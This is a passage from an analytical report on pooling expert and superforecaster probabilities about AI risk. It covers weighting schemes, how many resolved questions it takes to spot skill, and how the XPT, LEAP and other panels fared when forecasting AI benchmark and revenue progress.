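Separate figures let readers apply their own views about AI progress. Someone who considers the rapid scenario almost certain can start from 10% for the century, and someone who rules it out can start from a lower figure. A pooled forecast would mix the experts' opinions about how fast AI will improve with their opinions about how dangerous it would be. However, each figure is still a median, and the median can be 10% even if nearly half of the experts said 1% or less.

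### When a decision needs one number

The main objection to separate reporting is that decisions often need a single number. An official who would approve a safety measure at 20% but reject it at 0.12% still has to make one decision. If the organisers don't combine the forecasts, the official will have to, probably without a stated rule. Two officials could weight the groups differently, each perhaps favouring the group they already agreed with. Nobody could check their weights or learn from the results.

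Sometimes both groups' forecasts lead to the same decision, so the official can avoid the problem. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration argued that policy should be the same whether there is a 1% or a 25% chance that 60% of humanity will die, since both chances are far too high.

In other cases the decision depends on the weights. Suppose the measure is worth its cost only if the chance of an existential catastrophe is above 5%. If the official combines the forecasts of 20% and 0.12% with a linear pool, they should approve the measure if the concerned group deserves more than about 25% of the weight. With a logarithmic pool, the concerned group would need more than about 71%. Choosing the weight is still difficult, but colleagues can now see the official's judgment and argue about it. If only a combined figure of 10.1% or 1.7% had been published, the choice of formula would have determined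 the decision, and few readers would have noticed.

Another response is to give decision-makers a lower and an upper bound on the probability instead of a single figure. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than randomness. It proposes reporting the two bounds, which it calls belief and plausibility. For example, if a die has a star on one side and possibly on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (belief) and at most 4/6 (plausibility). The two figures would show how much is unknown, but the official would still need a rule for acting when the threshold falls between them.

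Organisers can meet much of the objection by publishing a pooled forecast beside the group figures, along with the formula and weights they chose before seeing the answers. Officials who need one number then have a default, and those who disagree with the weights can use their own.

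## How many resolved questions it takes to find better forecasters

Supporters of equal weights doubt that organisers have long enough records to identify the better forecasters. The length needed depends on how much the combined forecast improves if organisers pick the right people, how much it worsens if they pick the wrong ones, and how quickly scores separate skill from luck.

### The best weights and the cost of a wrong guess

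Here, a forecaster's error is the difference between their forecast and the right answer. For a yes-or-no event, the right answer is the probability that the evidence justifies. Someone who says 70% when the evidence justifies 60% is off by 10 percentage points, whether or not the event happens.

Suppose the forecasters' errors are independent and centred on zero, and forecaster i's errors have variance vᵢ. The error of a linear pool then has variance:

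w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + wₙ²vₙ

Moving a little weight from forecaster j to forecaster i changes this by an amount proportional to wᵢvᵢ − wⱼvⱼ. At the best weights no such move helps, so wᵢvᵢ must be the same for everybody. Each person's weight is therefore proportional to one over their error variance:

wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ)

With these weights, the pool's error variance is 1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ).

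Now take a panel of five in which one person is typically off by 10 percentage points and the other four by 20. If 10 points count as one unit, the best forecaster's error variance is 1 and everyone else's is 4. The best weights are a half for the best forecaster and an eighth for each of the others:

| Weights | Pool's error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.68 | 8.2 points |
| Half on the best forecaster | 0.50 | 7.1 points |
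| Half on one of the others | 1.20 | 11.0 points |

An equally weighted average is already more accurate than the best forecaster, whose own forecasts are off by 10 points. The right weights reduce the variance by a further 0.18, but giving half the weight to the wrong person raises it by 0.52, almost three times as much. The organisers must pick the right person about 74% of the time for unequal weights to reduce the variance on average. A random pick would be right 20% of the time.

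### When organisers can see the errors directly

Suppose the organisers give half the weight to whoever had the lowest total squared error on past questions. In the most favourable case, they can see the size of each error, the errors follow a bell curve and the questions are unrelated. The best forecaster then has the lowest total 50% of the time after two questions, 69% after four and 81% after six.

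The organisers therefore pass the 74% mark at the fifth question, but they have gained very little by then. Even after six questions, occasional wrong picks keep the pool's average error variance at 0.63, which is 7% lower than with equal weights. It would be 26% lower if the organisers knew for certain who the best forecaster was.

Five questions are enough only because the best forecaster is so much better than the rest. If the gap in skill is smaller, the organisers need a longer record and gain less from it:

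| Best forecaster's error variance (others: 4) | Equal weights | Best weights | Improvement | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 26% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 7% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1% | more than 50 |

In the last row, organisers would need more than 50 questions for an improvement of at most 1%. They need the most resolved questions when the possible improvement is smallest, which explains much of the forecast combination puzzle.

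### Why yes-or-no outcomes need far more questions

Organisers can see errors directly when experts estimate quantities, as in the classical model. If an expert predicts that an AI system will score 70 on a benchmark and it scores 62, the expert was 8 points too high. A yes-or-no outcome doesn't reveal the right probability, so organisers must infer errors from Brier scores.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the expected score of someone who forecasts q when the right probability is p:

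p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a forecaster says 70% when the evidence justifies 60%, the expected Brier score is 0.24 + 0.01, and only the 0.01 comes from the forecaster's error. The actual score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Luck matters less when comparing two people, because both face the same outcomes, but it still matters a lot. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities spread from 5% to 95%. In 92% of them, a forecaster who was typically 10 percentage points off outscored one who was typically 20 points off. If we could see each forecast's error directly, about five questions would separate the two equally well. Scoring against yes-or-no outcomes therefore takes roughly twenty times as many questions in this case, and the panel of five would need something like 100 questions to reach the 74% mark.

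Against a rival who was 15 points off, the same forecaster won only 78% of the time.

The difference between the two kinds of question helps explain why the classical model can work with ten test questions, while the Good Judgment Project used hundreds. Panels on AI risk mostly give probabilities, so they would probably need a track record closer in length to the project's.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how large a gap in scores luck alone can produce. If two people's forecasts are typically a distance d apart, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a chance variation with a standard deviation of:

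2d√(p(1 − p)) / √N

For events near 50%, the standard deviation of the gap in average scores is d/√N, where d is the difference between the two forecasts and N is the number of questions. With forecasts 0.1 apart and 100 questions, it is 0.01, so a gap below about 0.02 (two standard deviations) is weak evidence that one forecaster is better. With the 38 questions that have resolved in the XPT, that threshold rises to about 0.03.

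If one forecaster always gives exactly the right probability and another is always 10 percentage points off, the expected gap between their average Brier scores is only 0.01. When the probabilities are near 50%, it takes about 400 resolved questions for that gap to equal two standard deviations of its chance variation. Fewer questions are needed when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, because the chance variation is smaller.

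Some benchmarks of AI forecasters can collect enough questions, but few human experts will ever answer that many. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes one such benchmark, calculates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.003 to 0.008 between an AI forecaster and the market price.

### Picking winners from a large field

The top scorers in a large survey may not be its best forecasters. Aldous simulated a 100-question contest among 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

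The reason is that the best contestants all gave nearly the right probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Suppose the right probability for all 100 questions is 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25 in total. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% on each question expects to score 26, which is worse, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25. With a hundred such people in the contest, several will probably finish ahead of the perfect forecaster.

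When Aldous made all his simulated contestants less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, though winners still came from well outside the top few. He also notes that his contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. Real results are more encouraging than the simulation because superforecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next, which they would not have done if their selection had been mostly luck.

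A theorem gives a more general idea of the cost of choosing from a large field. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) calls the smallest number of questions that reliably finds a near-best forecaster the "event complexity" of a contest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that this number grows at least in proportion to:

log(n) / ε²

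In this bound, n is the number of forecasters, and ε is the largest allowed gap between the best forecaster's expected score and the chosen forecaster's. Going from 5 forecasters to 300 multiplies the bound by about 3.5. Halving ε multiplies it by four, so requiring someone very close to the best raises the bound more than having many forecasters does.

Organisers can use fewer resolved questions if they look for a good group of forecasters instead of a single winner. In Metaculus's bot tournament, about 200 questions were enough to find a good group of ten but not to rank its members. Learning a separate weight for every member of a big panel is harder. Neyman and Roughgarden prove an upper limit on their learning algorithm's total extra loss, and doubling the panel raises that limit by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8, although actual losses may be lower.

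### Related questions

All these calculations assume that the outcomes of different questions are independent, which is often untrue of questions about AI. Someone who expects rapid progress will assign high probabilities to large increases in benchmark scores, company revenues and automated research over the next year, and one fast or slow year will make most of those forecasts look good or bad together.

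If the gaps between two people's scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, N questions tell the organisers as much about the average gap as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 questions are worth about nine. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed ten.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that in the extreme case where the first outcome determines all the others, further questions don't help find the most accurate forecaster. It also notes that no contest, however many questions it asks, can guarantee finding that person for every possible set of questions.

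The Good Judgment Project had less of this problem because its questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice. Across more than 1,200 pairs of questions in each group of forecasters, the average correlation between people's probabilities for the two events was about 0.12. The correlation would probably be higher in a tournament entirely about AI, so 100 resolved AI questions may be much weaker evidence of skill than 100 geopolitical ones.

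### Errors that everyone shares

Weights also gain less when part of the error is common to the whole panel. Suppose all five forecasters in the first example have their own errors as before, plus a shared error of variance 1. The weights add up to 1, so the pool contains the whole shared error whatever the weights are:

| Variance of the shared error | Equal weights | Best weights | Improvement |
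|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.50 | 11% |
| 4 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 4% |

The best weights and the 74% mark are the same in every row because the shared error adds equally to the results of right and wrong guesses. But a shared error makes the better forecaster harder to find. If it raises everybody's forecast by 10 points, someone whose own error lowers their forecast by 10 points looks perfect.

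Forecasts about AI may well have large shared errors. In Alexander's account, top human forecasters and AI forecasters both kept underestimating AI progress. If every forecast on a panel is too low, giving more weight to the least wrong ones helps, but the pool can't rise above the highest forecast unless organisers also correct the forecasts upward. Estimating that correction again requires resolved questions, and all the questions affected by one fast year of AI progress together provide little more than one observation of the shared error.

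### Bias, information and noise

A superforecaster could be more accurate than other people for several reasons, and how much weighting improves the pooled forecast depends on the reason. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces the BIN model, a statistical model for telling these reasons apart.

In their example, someone flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25% before any flip. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, so these forecasts vary from round to round because the forecaster has information. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands on heads 60% of the time says 36% before any flip, which is bias. Someone who mistakes the result of an unrelated flip for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing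 to do with the outcome.

In the full model, an event happens if Z, the sum of all relevant signals in the world, is positive. Each forecaster bases their forecast on their own imperfect reading of Z. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average of Z, information is the covariance between the reading and Z, and noise is the rest of the reading's variance.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. On 140 questions, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone. The table shows how much each component of the superforecasters' advantage was worth, as a percentage of the other group's expected score in the model:

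| Superforecasters compared with | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the improvement in both rows. The researchers were almost certain that superforecasters had less noise and more information than either untrained individuals or trained teams. They were less sure about bias, giving a 90% probability that superforecasters were less biased than untrained individuals and a 73% probability that they were less biased than trained teams.

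This matters for weighting because averaging also reduces noise. If four people have independent errors, each with variance 4, the error of their average has variance 1, the same as that of the best forecaster in the example. An organiser can therefore make up for noisy forecasters by adding more of them. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the panel shares, and it can dilute information that only a few people have.

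The split has limits as a guide to other panels. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that what they call noise may include systematic effects missing from the model. They also count overconfidence as noise, but averaging won't remove it if all the forecasters are overconfident about the same questions. Superforecasters also worked in teams together, so teamwork as well as individual skill may have lowered their noise.

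In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues examined pooling rules in the same way. They found that averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. But averaging also increased bias and reduced information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, partly because a plain average is often too close to 50%.

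They then tried rules that learn from past questions. These could give more weight to recent forecasts, give more weight to people who had been accurate and updated often, or recalibrate the average by shifting and extremizing it. Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination of recalibration and weighting. For superforecasters, simple averaging did as well as the trained rules except shortly before a question resolved, so most of the disagreement among them was probably noise.

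This result is weaker evidence against accuracy weights than it looks, because the test gave more accurate forecasters only slightly more weight. Among people who updated equally often, someone with an average Brier score of 0.10 could have at most 1.2 times the weight of someone with 0.25. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm, by contrast, gave its best ordinary forecaster about 16 times the median person's weight. The test doesn't show whether stronger weights would have helped more.

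The researchers suspect that information matters less for distant events because forecasters are about equally ignorant of them. That would favour averaging for forecasts about 2050 or 2100. But the longest horizon they studied was 60 days, and panels on AI may include company insiders, who may know more than the other forecasters.

### What a pool can guarantee without any record

Organisers with no resolved questions can still ask how badly a pooling rule could do when nobody knows which forecasters have what evidence. Researchers call this problem robust aggregation.

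*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) assumes that the experts are calibrated and share a prior probability, and that the organiser sees only their forecasts. The regret of a rule for combining the forecasts is the most by which its expected Brier score can be worse than that of someone who has all the experts' evidence.

Suppose one of two experts knows everything the other knows and more, but the organiser can't tell which one. A plain average does worst when the less informed expert knows nothing and says 50%, while the other knows the answer and says 0% or 100%. The average is then 25% or 75%, which is 25 points off, for a loss of 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Arieli and colleagues prove that a different rule never loses more than 0.0225 on average, and that no rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

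Their rule gives more weight to forecasts further from 50%. When the two forecasts are no more than 40 points apart, each one's weight is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). Forecasts of 10% and 40% get weights of 73% and 27%, so the pooled forecast is 18%, while the plain average is 25%. When the forecasts are further apart, the rule uses the square roots of these weights, which makes them more even. Adopting the more extreme forecast would be a mistake, with a worst case of at least 0.071, because the better-informed expert sometimes has evidence that pulls them back towards the middle.

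The rule treats the two experts as exchangeable, since their weights depend only on what they say. Chen and colleagues show that an organiser can do better by also knowing how each expert's forecasts are distributed over many questions. In the earlier example, Ann answered 20% to everything while Ben answered 5% or 80%. If the organiser already knows that both are calibrated and that one knows strictly more, Ben must be that one, because his forecasts are more spread out. The organiser can then follow Ben and lose nothing, even before any question resolves.

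However, an overconfident expert's forecasts are also spread out. The organiser would still need resolved questions to establish that Ben is calibrated.

*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) also combines calibrated experts' forecasts without using outcomes. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient. One doctor gives the first two types a 30% risk of a disease and the third type 70%. Another gives the first type 10% and the other two 60%. Because both doctors are calibrated, the first type's risk is 10% and the first two types average 30%, so the second type's risk must be 50%. The third type's is 70%. The combined forecasts distinguish all three types, which neither doctor did. This works when many cases fall into known types, but the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 arises only once.

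With many experts, the guarantees nearly disappear unless the organiser knows the prior probability. Suppose three-quarters of a very large panel say 75% and the rest say 25%. Arieli and colleagues show that the panel could split this way if the event had a prior probability of 50% and will happen, or if it had a prior probability of 70% and won't. As the panel grows, no rule for combining the forecasts can do noticeably better in the worst case than always saying 50%, even if the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome.

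Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, get more useful guarantees by assuming that the experts' evidence overlaps in a particular way, so that each expert adds less when the organiser already has the others' evidence. They measure a rule by how much it improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement that all the evidence together would allow. For five experts, the guaranteed shares are:

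| Method | Guaranteed share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Trust one expert at random | 20% |
| Average the forecasts | 34% |
| Best conceivable rule without the prior | at most 36% |
| Extremize the average away from a known prior | 41% |

Without the prior, or base rate, no rule for combining forecasts can guarantee much better accuracy than the plain average. An organiser who can establish a base rate can guarantee better accuracy than any rule that lacks one, and needs no record of the individual forecasters.

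## Who has forecast AI progress more accurately

Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to compare domain experts with superforecasters. The experts have mostly been more accurate, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the gap between them is small compared with the error they shared.

### The first results of the XPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half domain experts (accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89). Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type and could revise their answers. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that there were 59 questions and that participants typically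 spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers gave them incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion hardly moved either side, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

The tournament's experts came from several fields, so some fields had few specialists. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview that the tournament had only about ten nuclear experts (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

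The first results appeared in September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes. (The institute's count is higher than 59 probably because many questions asked about several dates.) Four of the outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the result AI achieved:

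| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but the results are far from independent because they all come from one period of fast progress. If the gaps between the groups' scores had a correlation of 0.5 between questions, the four questions would give organisers about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

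Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored almost the same. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to luck. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

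On the full set of questions, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so pooling forecasts helped far more than choosing the best group would have.

Even the median did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suit simple formulas. Still, a trend line takes little effort to produce, so organisers could add one to a panel as an extra forecast and score it like the others.

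Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had superforecasters predict AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Accounts of the contest differ on who did worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than superforecasters did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both groups underestimated progress at first, but machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated it. The two accounts may describe different years.

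### What better weights would have gained

The olympiad question shows how little weighting the two groups differently could have achieved. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a perfect forecast would have been 100%:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters alone | 2.3% | 0.955 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.5% | 0.912 |
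| Linear pool, equal weights | 5.5% | 0.894 |
| Experts alone | 8.6% | 0.835 |

An organiser who knew in 2022 that the experts would do better could have ignored the superforecasters. That would have reduced the linear pool's error by 0.06, to 0.835. It would have multiplied the pool's odds by 1.6, but they would still have had to be nearly 11 times higher to reach even odds. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse. With a = 1.5, it lowers the linear pool from 5.5% to 1.4%.

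Weighting individual forecasters could have improved the combined forecast more than weighting groups, since some participants must have given higher probabilities than their group's figure. But the organisers would have had to choose those people in 2022, before any of these questions had resolved.

One surprising event is weak evidence, but the three benchmarks provide a second check. If the percentages are the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50% over many benchmarks. The experts averaged 30%, the superforecasters 12%, and an equally weighted pool of the two 21%. Using only the experts' forecasts would have moved the average a little under a third of the way from the pool's 21% to 50%.

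Closing the rest of that gap would have required a correction to everybody's forecasts, which might go wrong if progress slowed.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP should eventually provide a much better comparison, because the same large groups answer new questions every month, with detailed rules for deciding the answers. Murphy and colleagues tie panellists' pay to their accuracy and planned from the start to compare the groups, but the institute apparently has not yet published accuracy scores by group.

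The fullest review so far is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He chose which forecasts to compare, and his conclusion fits his argument in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. However, he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

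The main comparisons, with figures from Todd, Murphy and colleagues and the institute's summaries, are:

| Quantity | Forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | By 2030: experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | By the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
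| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | By the end of 2026: superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

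The expert panel underestimated AI progress on coding, but the result is less impressive than it looks because a few problems make a big difference to the size of the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, the level the median expert had predicted for 2030. A comment under the post points out that the test had only 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Models that had each solved one problem had not all solved the same one, and together they had already solved three. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

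Panellists had unusually recent information when forecasting task length. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to what the median expert and superforecaster expected by the end of the year. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track. If he was right, all three groups' forecasts were much too low, and the differences between them hardly matter.

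A record score can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can fail at any time, while one that is too high can fail only once its deadline passes. A review published in October 2026 of forecasts for December will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters erred equally in both directions. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, where AI passed a 2030 forecast in 2026, but it is a reason not to judge forecasters by counting early misses.

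### Superforecasters may no longer be the slowest

LEAP's later waves suggest that giving superforecasters less weight on every AI question because of the XPT result could backfire. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. An organiser who favoured experts over superforecasters would have got a forecast of slower progress.

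Superforecasters had also revised their views more than experts had. LEAP panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, which halved the gap between the groups.

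Superforecasters' predictions about AI's forecasting ability may be another example. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat the institute's forecasting benchmark by 2028, earlier than other groups expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes that summary and objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish". By July, the institute thought AI had probably already matched superforecasters on the benchmark.

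Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, and may also have learned more about AI, as most people have since 2022. Either way, a group's average error from 2022 is a poor guide to its error in 2026, so organisers should estimate weights from recent forecasts by the people on the panel.

### AI researchers, company leaders and AI 2027

The largest error came from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024, who Todd reports included more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

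The experts on LEAP, answering a similar question in 2025, expected a solution sooner. They gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. According to Todd, formal validation of the September solution could take several years. If the question resolves as yes, the median forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16, the highest quarter of forecasts will score less than 0.04, and the lowest quarter will score more than 0.49. These scores don't reflect how surprised most of the experts would have been by the timing, because someone who expected a solution in 2038 and someone who expected one in 2026 could both have said 90%.

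Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, although he expected faster progress than most of the panel. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Weighting forecasters by their records up to 2025 would probably not have helped much with this question, because almost everybody with a record expected progress to be slower than it was.

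Company leaders have made the opposite mistake, according to Todd, by predicting progress slightly too early. He estimates that what they said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. A panel could correct for such a steady bias by moving the leaders' dates later. However, Todd worked out this rule after seeing the results. He also relied on public statements that rarely included probabilities, so most of them can't be given a Brier score.

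AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent public predictions about AI and found that four had failed. Three of those came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. The site names no author, selects the most prominent predictions, and counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure, so the two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The leaders' boldest claim is also still open. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

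The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might rapidly automate its own development, has been one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places 12 months after its publication would take 13 to 17 months. The scenario underestimated revenue growth, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

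The scenario describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, not their median forecast. The most likely date is usually earlier than the median, because delays can be very long while the speed of progress is limited. If events are moving slightly slower than the scenario, the authors' medians might have been about right. Organisers who want to score the authors should use the medians.

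### Knowledge or a lean towards fast progress

AI experts may have beaten superforecasters because they understood AI better, or because they expect technology in general to move fast and AI did. We can't tell which from the four AI outcomes in the XPT, because AI did better than expected on all of them. A person who knew nothing about AI but gave a 90% probability to every impressive result would have beaten both groups.

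How each group ranked the results is also only weak evidence that the experts were more accurate. Both groups thought the QuALITY result was the most likely and the olympiad gold the least likely. They disagreed about whether the MATH or MMLU result was more likely, but the experts' main advantage was that they gave every result a higher probability.

The climate questions from the same tournament suggest that the experts were more accurate about AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected more technological progress than the superforecasters,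 but here that made them less accurate. The experts in climate technology and the experts in AI were probably different people. But if specialists in general expect fast progress in their own field, they will seem knowledgeable whenever progress is fast.

A survey by the AI Digest website allows a better test, because its questions went both ways. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 respondents, mostly junior people with some experience in AI, who forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they leaned heavily towards fast progress. These were some of their median forecasts:

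| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

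This group forecast FrontierMath results well, while LEAP's panel did badly. The group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than what most LEAP panellists later expected for the end of 2026. But its members overestimated software repair and public concern, and greatly underestimated hacking and revenue.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, though the difference was not significant. Belief in fast progress was therefore not a sign of skill among these respondents, though it may have helped them as a whole to beat the LEAP panel on FrontierMath.

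Lean and knowledge can be measured separately when forecasters predict several quantities. Suppose Julia and Karl forecast AI's scores on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Julia's forecast | Karl's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 70 |

Each person's average squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

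Julia's errors average zero but vary, so her average squared error is 0 + 250 = 250. Karl is 20 points too low on every benchmark, so his is 400 + 0 = 400. Julia scores better even though she can't tell one benchmark from another and Karl knows exactly how far apart the results will be. If progress had been slower and every result 30 points lower, Julia's average squared error would have been 1,150 and Karl's 100.

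Julia may know how fast AI will progress overall, which is real knowledge too, but one fast year is only a single test of whether she does. The variance of the errors is easier to measure within a year, because each extra benchmark adds some evidence about who can tell the benchmarks apart. Organisers could also correct Karl's forecasts by adding 20 points, as long as he keeps underestimating by the same amount, but no such correction would improve Julia's.

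In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for the four percentage-scored benchmarks were too low overall, but this accounted for only about 28% of their average squared error. The rest came from misjudging the benchmarks relative to one another, especially Cybench. Some respondents ignored the existing trend on Cybench, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. Knowing how the companies behave might have improved the Cybench forecast. General optimism about AI would have raised that forecast too, but it would also have raised the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was already too high.

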